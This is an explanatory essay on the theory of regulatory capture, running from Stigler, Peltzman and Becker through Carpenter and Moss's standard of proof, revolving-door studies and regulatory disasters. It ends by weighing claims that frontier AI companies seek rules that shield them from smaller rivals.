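# Regulatory capture: Stigler's theory and its relevance to AI governance

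## Why did Stigler think regulation serves the industries it regulates?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, according to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). Most discussions of it start from the work of George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who won the Nobel prize in 1982. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. The article doesn't use the phrase "regulatory capture", but the two have been closely associated ever since. Critics have blamed capture for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, and now raise it in disputes over artificial intelligence.

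Stigler was attacking the public interest theory, which holds that regulation exists to correct market failures, such as monopoly or pollution, for the public's benefit. Richard Posner, in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), wrote that this view dominated from 1887, when Congress passed the first Interstate Commerce Act, to about 1958, and that it rested on the assumptions that markets left alone work badly and that regulation costs almost nothing. Some political scientists and historians already doubted it. Samuel Huntington in 1952 and Marver Bernstein in 1955 described how the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the agency that regulated the railroads, had come to serve them. Both drew on an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the commission, since with age it would take "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and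 Moss point out, the letter shows only that Olney predicted this. In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko went further and argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start. In Posner's view, these accounts did not explain why the regulated firms should win and their customers lose, or why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not have prevented its creation.

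In 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the effect of state regulation on electricity prices and found no evidence that consumers gained. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues trace Stigler's 1971 article to that result, which raised the question of why regulation persists if it fails at its announced purpose. Stigler answered by treating regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. He expected the usual tools of economics to show who gets it.

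### What an industry wants from the state

The state can coerce people, which no firm can legally do. It can take money through taxes and forbid people to trade. Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from this power.

The simplest benefit an industry can seek from the state is a cash subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, some of it for planes that carried no mail. An industry can also ask the state to control the entry of new firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not let any new trunk carrier start since the board's creation in 1938. In road haulage, would-be carriers filed more than 5,000 applications a year, yet the number of licensed interstate carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously. An industry may also want the state to intervene in the markets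 for related products. Butter producers want it to suppress margarine, a substitute, and airlines want it to subsidise airports, which they need. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices, because entry control is not always enough. A licensed trucking firm can still add trucks and undercut the others.

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, and he used the oil import quotas of his day to explain why it would prefer this to cash. The quotas limited foreign oil, which raised the price of petroleum products and cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but subsidies attract new firms. If 100 refiners share $2.5 billion, each receives $25 million. If the money draws in another 100 firms, each share falls to $12.5 million, and it keeps falling as long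 as entry is profitable. A restriction keeps its value when existing firms hold it and newcomers cannot easily obtain it. This is entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep rivals out. Stigler made an exception for industries whose supply can hardly expand, since their members can safely take the cash.

Posner was not persuaded by the oil example, because Congress could have limited the subsidy to companies that existed on the day of the grant, which would have kept newcomers out at half the cost to the public. He also thought Stigler too quick to dismiss the official reason for the quotas, national defence. Stigler had argued that a government worried about wartime supply would have used a tariff, since the treasury would then have kept the revenue. But after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, relying less on imported oil no longer looked absurd, and Posner suggested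 that the quotas came from both public and private motives.

Stigler thought an industry could not get everything a private cartel would want from regulation. Political bargaining gives small firms more weight than their output would. Under the original oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input, against 3.8 percent for the largest. Official procedure is also slow and costly, and it gives outsiders a hearing, which made it hard for railroads to close unprofitable lines.

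### Why politicians supply it

Stigler thought that a policy that takes $5 billion from the public to give an industry something worth $2.5 billion would lose a direct and informed vote. But voters almost never cast such votes. They choose a representative every few years, with one vote covering hundreds of issues, and learning about any one of them takes time.

Individuals had little reason to learn about the oil quotas. The United States had roughly 205 million people in 1970, so the quotas cost each of them about $24 a year, or a little under $100 for a family of four. Spending an evening studying oil policy was not worth it for that sum, given the negligible chance of changing the policy. But a company that collected 4 percent of the industry's gain received $100 million a year, and could profitably employ a staff of lobbyists to protect it.

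The economist Mancur Olson made the general form of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each has a reason to "free ride" by leaving the work to others. In a small group with large individual stakes, a single member may gain enough to pay for the campaign alone, and members will notice who is shirking. Among millions of consumers with $24 each at stake, nobody gains enough to pay for a campaign, and shirking goes unnoticed.

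Political parties, the sellers in this market, need votes and resources. An industry can provide campaign money, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and efforts to persuade voters. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded campaigns to elect a more obliging successor, and cannot expect enough support to make up for this from people who were each spared a loss of a few dollars. Competition between parties limits what they can demand in return for favours, because a party that demands too much can lose to one that asks for less.

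Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that, beyond the waste from higher prices, the money and effort people spend on winning transfers are also a loss to society. Anne Krueger, who studied the competition for import licences, named this spending "rent-seeking" in 1974.

A group's small size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Farmers, barbers and truckers are numerous, and all of them obtained protective regulation, while Posner had the impression that highly concentrated industries obtained it less often. He reasoned that a few large firms can often collude privately, so they need the state less. Large groups cannot collude this way, so they want regulation more, and they also bring more votes. This is reasonable, but the theory can then explain success by small and large groups alike, which is why Posner called the theory "spongy".

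### Two tests, on trucks and licences

Unlike the earlier writers, Stigler tried to test the idea with statistics. His first test looked at the weight limits American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking business from the railroads, chiefly on short hauls. If railroads influenced the limits, states where the average rail haul was short should have had the strictest ones. Stigler also expected higher limits where the roads could bear heavy vehicles and where many farmers owned trucks, because farmers were politically powerful.

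For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, all three predictions held. Each additional 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,870 pounds higher, and the three factors together accounted for half of the variation between states (R² = 0.50). The regression for six-wheel trucks in 46 states showed a larger rail-haul effect, 7,880 pounds per 100 miles, but was weaker overall, with an R² of 0.24 and no statistically significant effect of road quality. There was also some direct evidence, since Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

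The second test was occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise a trade without a licence. Stigler tested whether states licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, earlier where the occupation was larger (more votes) or more concentrated in big cities (easier to organise). States where the share of physicians in large cities was ten percentage points higher licensed them about 2.4 years earlier. But the results were poor overall. Only nine of the 22 coefficients were significant, and the two factors explained less than 1 percent of the variation for embalmers. When Stigler pooled the occupations, only urban concentration mattered, which fits the argument about organisation better than the one about votes. He called the results "not robust" and blamed crude data. For example, he had used 1930 figures for barbers, although 14 states were licensing them by 1910.

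A comparison of professions in 1960 gave Stigler a little more support. Licensed professions had average incomes of about $8,700, against $5,800 for unlicensed ones, and their members were much less likely to work for an employer with a reason to resist licensing. He assumed that the income gap predated the licences, but had no data to show it.

Posner knew of three studies that tested Stigler's theory rather than the looser idea that interest groups matter, and he thought only the one on trucks clearly supported it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has another explanation for that result, which Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese describe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In a thinly populated state, goods travel further by rail to reach a scattered population, and heavy trucks are less dangerous because fewer people are on the roads. Low population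 density could therefore produce both long rail hauls and generous weight limits, even if the legislature thought only of public safety. Stigler's regression did not include density, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The licensing results have the same weakness, since a government that wanted to protect patients from quacks might well begin where there were the most practitioners and patients. The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain this way and are probably the article's best evidence of railroad influence.

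Stigler later went much further, writing in a 1975 note (quoted by Carpenter and Moss) that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. But almost any regulation makes somebody richer. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is "virtually certain to succeed", whatever the lawmakers intended. In an essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter gives an example of how Stigler's inference can fail. An unbiased drug regulator will know more about old companies than new ones because it has seen more of their products. It may then reasonably approve the old companies' drugs faster, which will look to an outside observer like a favour to established firms.

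### Peltzman's correction

Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, made the most important revision to this theory. In Stigler's version, one group wins and everyone else pays. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman put the argument into mathematics and showed that a politician who wants as much support as possible will nearly always divide the gains among several groups.

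Let *p* be the price that the regulator sets and π(*p*) the industry's profit at that price. Political support is *M*(*p*, π(*p*)). It falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and it rises with profit, because producers reward the politician. Write *M*ₚ for the change in support when the price goes up slightly and profit stays the same (a negative number), and *M*π for the change when profit goes up slightly (a positive one). At the price that maximises support, a small change in price makes no difference:

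*M*ₚ + *M*π · π′(*p*) = 0, so π′(*p*) = −*M*ₚ / *M*π.

The right-hand side is positive, so profit must still be rising with price at the price the politician chooses. A monopolist would keep raising the price until profit stopped rising, where π′(*p*) = 0. The political price is therefore below the monopoly price.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that consumers buy 100 − *p* units of a good at a price of *p* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. If the regulator lowers the price to $58, profit falls by only $4, while consumers gain $82. Near the monopoly price, a politician can therefore please consumers at almost no cost to the industry. How far the price falls depends on how much support each side offers. If a dollar of benefit to consumers wins half as much support as a dollar of profit, the best price for the politician is about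 $47. The industry then earns about $1,420, still most of the $1,600 that a private cartel would earn. The industry would get the full monopoly price only if consumers offered no resistance.

Peltzman predicted from this that regulation should appear mostly in industries that are either monopolies or highly competitive, because a politician has little to gain by moving a price that is already in between. That would explain why governments regulated both telephone companies and taxis. Regulators should also favour producers in a depression and consumers in a boom. In a growing industry, consumers should do better over time. Peltzman noted that this fits Stigler and Friedland's electricity study, which estimated that regulation had no effect on rates in 1912 but reduced them by about 10 percent in 1937. The same logic applies among producers and among consumers, so some customers may get a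 subsidised price at the expense of others.

In 1983 Gary Becker, also at Chicago, shifted attention from the politician to the competing groups. In his model, every group spends money and effort on political pressure, and taxes on some groups pay for subsidies to others. Most transfers are wasteful, so the losers lose more than the winners gain. The greater the waste, the more the losers lose for each dollar the winners receive, and the more reason they have to fight the transfer. Wasteful policies are therefore at a disadvantage against less wasteful ones. Policies that correct a real market failure have an advantage because they produce a net gain, which gives some group a reason to fight for them.

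### Deregulation, and the rules that industry fought

Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" benefits the regulated industry soon became harder to defend. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States abolished much of the regulation he had used as evidence, including entry controls in trucking and airlines. Over roughly the same period, it adopted many health, safety and environmental rules that the affected industries opposed. In an anniversary essay for ProMarket, Coglianese counts the failure to account for deregulation among the article's main weaknesses and doubts that the theory can explain the new rules.

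The later models partly explain deregulation. If politicians regulate in order to distribute an industry's profits, they have less reason to continue when the profits are gone, as the railroads' were by the 1970s. Penn Central, the largest railroad, went bankrupt in 1970. Trucking is harder to explain, because the truckers and their unions were still profiting from regulation and lobbied hard to keep it. Peltzman, who worked on transport reform in the Nixon White House, describes what happened in an essay for Lancieri and colleagues. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the reformers to drop their plan because most members had truckers and a local branch of the truckers' union in their districts. Four years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within another five years Congress had enacted all of it. In the meantime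 inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was spending billions of dollars on bankrupt railroads. Becker's model fits this well enough in hindsight, since the cost of the policy to everyone else had grown, but nobody could have used it in 1971 to predict when the truckers would lose. Peltzman concedes that economists still have no good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

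The health and environmental rules are a more serious problem for the theory. Peltzman's model allows consumers to win something, but the people who benefit from cleaner air are the kind of large, scattered group that Olson expected to stay unorganised. Becker's model explains these rules better, because pollution is a market failure and reducing it can produce a net gain. But this moves the theory back towards the public-interest theory it was supposed to replace. Posner had recognised in 1974 that if an interest group can include nearly everyone, the term just means the public.

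Carpenter's history of drug regulation shows that the established drug makers fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, although they stood to gain most from them. A defender of Stigler could still say that such rules secretly suited large companies, which could bear the costs more easily than small ones, but the drug makers' opposition is evidence that this isn't why the rules were adopted.

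Peltzman's own solution was to keep only part of Stigler's claim. In a later reassessment, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he gives up the idea that industries usually acquire their regulation, and accepts that they often, "perhaps mainly", resist it. He still holds that they have great influence over an agency once it exists, because they keep paying attention after the public has stopped. An industry can also gain from a law it never wanted. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but complying with it was expensive, and Peltzman argues that this drove many smaller banks out of the market.

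## How can capture be proved, and how common is it?

Peltzman's narrower claim, that industries gain influence over an agency once it exists, still needs proof in each case. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Carpenter and Moss noticed commentators making dozens of accusations of capture with little solid evidence. In response, they derived a standard of proof from their definition of capture, under which an industry must have redirected regulation deliberately and repeatedly.

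Anyone who alleges capture must do three things. First, they must say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. Second, they must show that policy moved away from that benchmark and towards the industry's interests. Third, they must show that the industry wanted this shift and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

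Carpenter and Moss leave open how to measure the public interest. One could use the repeated choices of elected majorities, or economists' estimates of costs and benefits. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing what an agency does with what Congress told it to do in the statute. This is practical, because courts already make such comparisons. But this test cannot detect capture of the legislature itself, because then the statute already contains what the industry wanted. Stigler's examples, truck weight limits and occupational licensing, were mostly laws of this kind.

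An industry's gains don't prove capture unless the rest of the test is also met, as Noll's warning about the search for winners implies. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. The decision limited the room for new stations, and economists later treated it as a classic case of capture. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, reports that Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record and found the broadcasters divided, with some of them the strongest supporters of expansion. Radio engineers opposed a wider band because they feared interference, manufacturers because it might make existing sets obsolete, and amateurs because they would lose frequencies.

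Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator in Stigler's article, probably comes closest to passing the whole test. Even in that case, they find the industry's role hard to prove.

### Kinds and degrees of capture

Stigler was concerned with entry-barrier capture. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or never made. Carpenter and Moss believe this is now the more common kind, because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, where compliance costs firms money. They give the example of two federal banking agencies that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Posner, in his chapter of their book, suggests retiring the word "capture", since a firm that wants to escape regulation is not trying to take control of it to use against competitors,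 but Carpenter and Moss keep the word for both kinds. The distinction matters for policy because abolishing the rules can end entry-barrier capture but would give firms engaged in corrosive capture what they want.

They also distinguish weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express this as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and η the net benefit a policy must provide to be worth choosing. Capture is strong when

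*B* − *K* − *C* < η.

Suppose a food-safety rule has benefits of $10 billion a year and costs of $6 billion, so its net benefit without capture is $4 billion. The best alternative has a net benefit, η, of $1 billion. If the industry gets inspections relaxed and the public loses $2 billion as a result, the rule still has a net benefit of $2 billion. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the inspections. If the loss is $3.5 billion, the rule's net benefit falls to $0.5 billion and the alternative is better, so capture is strong. The threshold between weak and strong capture is a loss of $3 billion. If the only alternative were no regulation, η would be zero and the threshold would rise to $4 billion.

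Capture is strong when it leaves a rule worse than no rule at all, however large or small the loss. A rule worth $50 billion could lose half its value and still be well worth keeping, while a barely worthwhile rule could do more harm than good after a small concession.

### How an industry gets its way

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models capture as a deal to hide information. Congress pays a monopoly to provide a service but does not know whether the firm's costs are high or low. A low-cost firm would like to pass for a high-cost one, because Congress would then pay it more than it needs. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that costs are low. The agency cannot forge evidence, but it can hide the proof and report that it found nothing. The firm may therefore pay the agency to keep quiet.

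Suppose the agency's silence is worth $12 million to the firm. Bribes and favours are inefficient payments because they carry legal risks and an official may value an expensive dinner at less than it costs. If the firm must spend $1.50 to give the agency something it values at $1, the most it can offer is worth $12 million ÷ 1.5 = $8 million to the agency. Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency an $8 million reward for disclosing the evidence. In general, the reward must equal the firm's stake divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the extra cost to the firm of transferring a dollar's worth of benefit.

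Congress can also reduce what the firm gains from the regulator's silence. A low-cost firm profits from pretending to have high costs because it can easily meet cost targets designed for a high-cost firm. If Congress reimburses more of a high-cost firm's expenses and rewards it less for savings, pretending becomes less profitable. If the firm's stake falls to $9 million, a reward of $6 million is enough. But a firm whose costs really are high then has less reason to economise, so the possibility of capture can raise prices even when nobody takes a bribe. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. The politicians in Stigler's theory might not want to pay for the evidence.

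Officials who refuse favours may still give in to threats. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) presents a model in which interest groups can harass policymakers, and honest and able leaders sometimes choose bad policies as a result. Di Tella told ProMarket that the idea came from watching reformers take on powerful interests and suffer for it personally, through smear campaigns or long lawsuits, often without help from their own parties. Threats are also harder to trace than bribes, because a successful threat never has to be carried out.

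In cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely take its interests for the public's. The legal scholar James Kwak, whose chapter Wallach summarises, says this can happen when regulators identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, or avoid conflict with people they meet regularly. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately set out to shape the regulators' thinking. A general change in economic opinion doesn't qualify, even if an industry profits from it. Kwak concedes that cultural capture may not meet their standard, and that it is hard to say whether financial deregulation was clearly against the public interest, given what people knew at the time.

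Industry-friendly rules can also come from a regulator who is trying to serve the public. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, in another chapter of the book, models industries so complex that the regulator depends on firms for information. Firms can use this dependence to get favourable terms, but the public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated. Wallach doubts McCarty's assumptions that a regulator could learn a rule's effects by spending enough and that firms fully understand the harm they may do to others. The second assumption fits banks before the 2008 crisis poorly.

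Close contact between regulators and industry also has benefits. Reiss (2014) argues that calling such contact "capture" condemns it in advance, although firms often have information nobody else has and give it more readily to a friendly regulator. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016), an industry that can sway a regulator only by supplying useful information has a reason to supply more, so making the regulator completely immune to influence is not generally best. The government does better to appoint someone who can be persuaded but starts out more hostile to the industry than the government is.

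### Evidence from the revolving door

Because staff move between regulators and the firms they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door, researchers can compare officials' decisions with their later careers. In theory, the prospect of such a move could lead officials either to go easy on a future employer or to enforce the rules aggressively to show how good they are.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners often leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. It linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.

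Patent examiners who later left for law firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that eventually hired them than to other firms. The gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for some examiners being more generous and some firms filing better applications. The examiners' grant rates were also 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was largest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

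This is good evidence that the prospect of a job changed officials' decisions in ways that harmed the public, but weaker evidence of what the law firms intended. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't require an explicit agreement, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, someone would still have to show that firms used jobs to obtain leniency.

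Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, suggests the opposite. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of them left for private law firms. The paper measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

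Lawyers who left for private firms had obtained higher damages on average, but did not differ on the other two measures. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28 percent higher damages and with increases of 6.8 percent in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These firms apparently valued lawyers who had proved themselves as opponents. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers bound for specialist firms if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firms employed many former SEC staff.

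The two results are compatible. A trial lawyer can demonstrate skill by winning a difficult case, while a patent examiner probably gains little with a future employer by rejecting its applications. The data also differed. Tabakovic and Wollmann could see refusals as well as grants, but deHaan and colleagues saw only cases that the SEC had decided to bring. If lawyers protected future employers' clients by never charging them, the SEC data would not show it. Findings in other research also vary by agency, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) points out, so we can learn little about capture just by counting officials who changed sides.

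### The 737 MAX and two other disasters

Accusations of capture are most common after disasters. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

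Federal law makes safety the FAA's highest priority, so safety is an easy benchmark for judging whether the agency has been captured. Compliance with the FAA's own technical rules would be a worse benchmark. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in its final report of September 2020 that officials considered the Boeing 737 MAX compliant, and the committee took this as a sign that the regulatory system itself was defective.

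There is also evidence of a shift towards Boeing's interests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The House committee found that FAA specialists had wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, but their managers overruled them after Boeing objected to the cost and delay. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew, but did not tell the agency, that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, with results the pilot called catastrophic.

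Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required the training. So it asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

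That admission complicates the case for capture, because a regulator that approves something on false information has been deceived, which is different from being captured. The rudder-cable decision is better evidence of capture, since FAA managers knew what their specialists thought and sided with Boeing. Delegation is harder to blame on Boeing alone. Congress had long permitted it, partly because the FAA lacked the staff to check everything. Boeing lobbied for a law that extended delegation, but Congress passed it in October 2018, too late to affect the MAX's certification. The findings are therefore stronger evidence of corrosive capture in particular decisions than of capture of the whole agency.

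The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, seemed an even clearer case after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Its officials had accepted bribes and excessive gifts from oil companies. But Christopher Carrigan, whose chapter Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that voters and elected politicians had also pushed the agency towards the industry by asking it both to expand production and to oversee it, aims that could conflict. Wallach notes that the agency was following a broad public consensus when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf to development. If the public interest is what elected majorities repeatedly choose, the policy was consistent with it. An economist who counted the expected cost of spills might disagree, but to prove capture would still have to show that the companies, rather than the voters, caused the policy.

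The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and described the regulators as captured. It found, for example, that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had told power companies they didn't have to plan for a prolonged loss of all electricity, and then asked them to write the justification.

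### How rare is strong capture?

Moss and Carpenter conclude that most, and perhaps all, regulation suffers from some weak capture, but they suspect that strong capture is quite rare. They base this on the existing literature and the studies in their book, which mostly concern American federal agencies and repeatedly found limits on industry influence. For instance, the mine-safety regulator changed its enforcement with the party in power and after well-publicised accidents, which would be unlikely if mining companies controlled it.

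This is a judgement about credible evidence, however, and their own standard makes such evidence hard to obtain. Cultural capture and threats leave few documents, so a requirement to prove intent will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may under-diagnose capture for this reason, but think over-diagnosis is currently far more common.

Wallach calls their definition "exceptionally demanding", though he thinks identifying the public interest is harder than proving intent. He also complains that some contributors to the book ignore the definition. Susan Webb Yackee, for example, inferred capture from the transport industry's consistent influence over federal rules, without saying what better rules would have looked like. Her data could not show whether the industry had captured the agency or persuaded it with better arguments.

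Tobacco regulation shows why the benchmark matters. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor, treated the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s and the 2009 law that finally gave it the power to do so as victories over industry influence. Wallach replies that Philip Morris lobbied aggressively for such regulation in the 2000s, and that the market leader would understandably want rules that made life difficult for new competitors. The company's intent and actions are in little doubt, but whether this was capture depends on whether the law was bad for the public.

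## Are AI companies using regulation to protect themselves?

Public-health groups campaigned for the 2009 tobacco law alongside Philip Morris. The economist Bruce Yandle had described such alliances in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, and found that some of the regulated companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Bootleggers support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day, while Baptists support them on moral grounds.

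Sixteen years later, Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act and then watch for violations. The bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Because they want less competition, they care most about a rule's details. Yandle's main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. This removed the main advantage of low-sulphur western coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. Yandle saw requirements for a particular technology, and stricter rules for new plants than for old ones, as signs of bootleggers' influence.

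The Baptists may still be right, so finding a bootlegger doesn't prove capture.

Critics of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, suspect them of being "bootleggers" who use the safety arguments of "Baptists" to seek commercial advantage. This charge of entry-barrier capture consists of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the companies ask for safety rules, the rules would burden smaller rivals and open-weight models more, the companies ask for the rules for this reason, and the public would lose.

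### What the companies have proposed

AI companies have asked for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. He added that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers.

In the summer of 2026 the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, because of fears about cyberattacks. Within about five weeks, the heads of three leading companies published plans for more permanent oversight, which Axios compared in *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration. That is an awkward choice because the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which then had two fatal crashes. Sam Altman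 of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI watchdog modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Later, developers could be required to pass the review before selling in the American market. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for the watchdog's board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source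 developers.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He claims that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which eliminates start-ups and open-source competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks also predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and hold America back in its competition with China.

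Amodei replied in August 2026 that the effect of regulation depends on the rule. He considered it too simple to see all regulation as capture, as Silicon Valley libertarians tend to, or to see it as a way to restrain corporations, as many other people do. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or covered only the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the enormous computing power needed to build and run it.

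### Would the rules keep rivals out?

A fixed cost of compliance is a greater burden for a small company than for a large one. Some of the clearest evidence from the technology industry concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but those among advertising suppliers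 persisted.

So a law can help the largest companies for a while, whether or not they wanted it passed. But the GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size, and websites may have dropped small suppliers out of caution, even when those suppliers could afford to comply.

American state laws on frontier AI are much narrower. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature originally limited its RAISE Act to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, but later amendments adopted a $500 million revenue threshold like California's. Established companies therefore face the stricter rules under these laws, which is the reverse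 of the pattern that made Yandle suspicious.

The thresholds protect start-ups better than they protect serious challengers. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.03 percent from Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026. A rival would lose the exemption long before it caught up. Even so, $20 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. An economist interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that the worry about regulatory barriers doesn't apply when a training run costs billions.

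The July proposals are harder to judge because much depends on details a future regulator would settle. Axios pointed out that the leading companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. A start-up with a frontier model would have to build all of this, and a long wait for approval could hurt it more than the fees.

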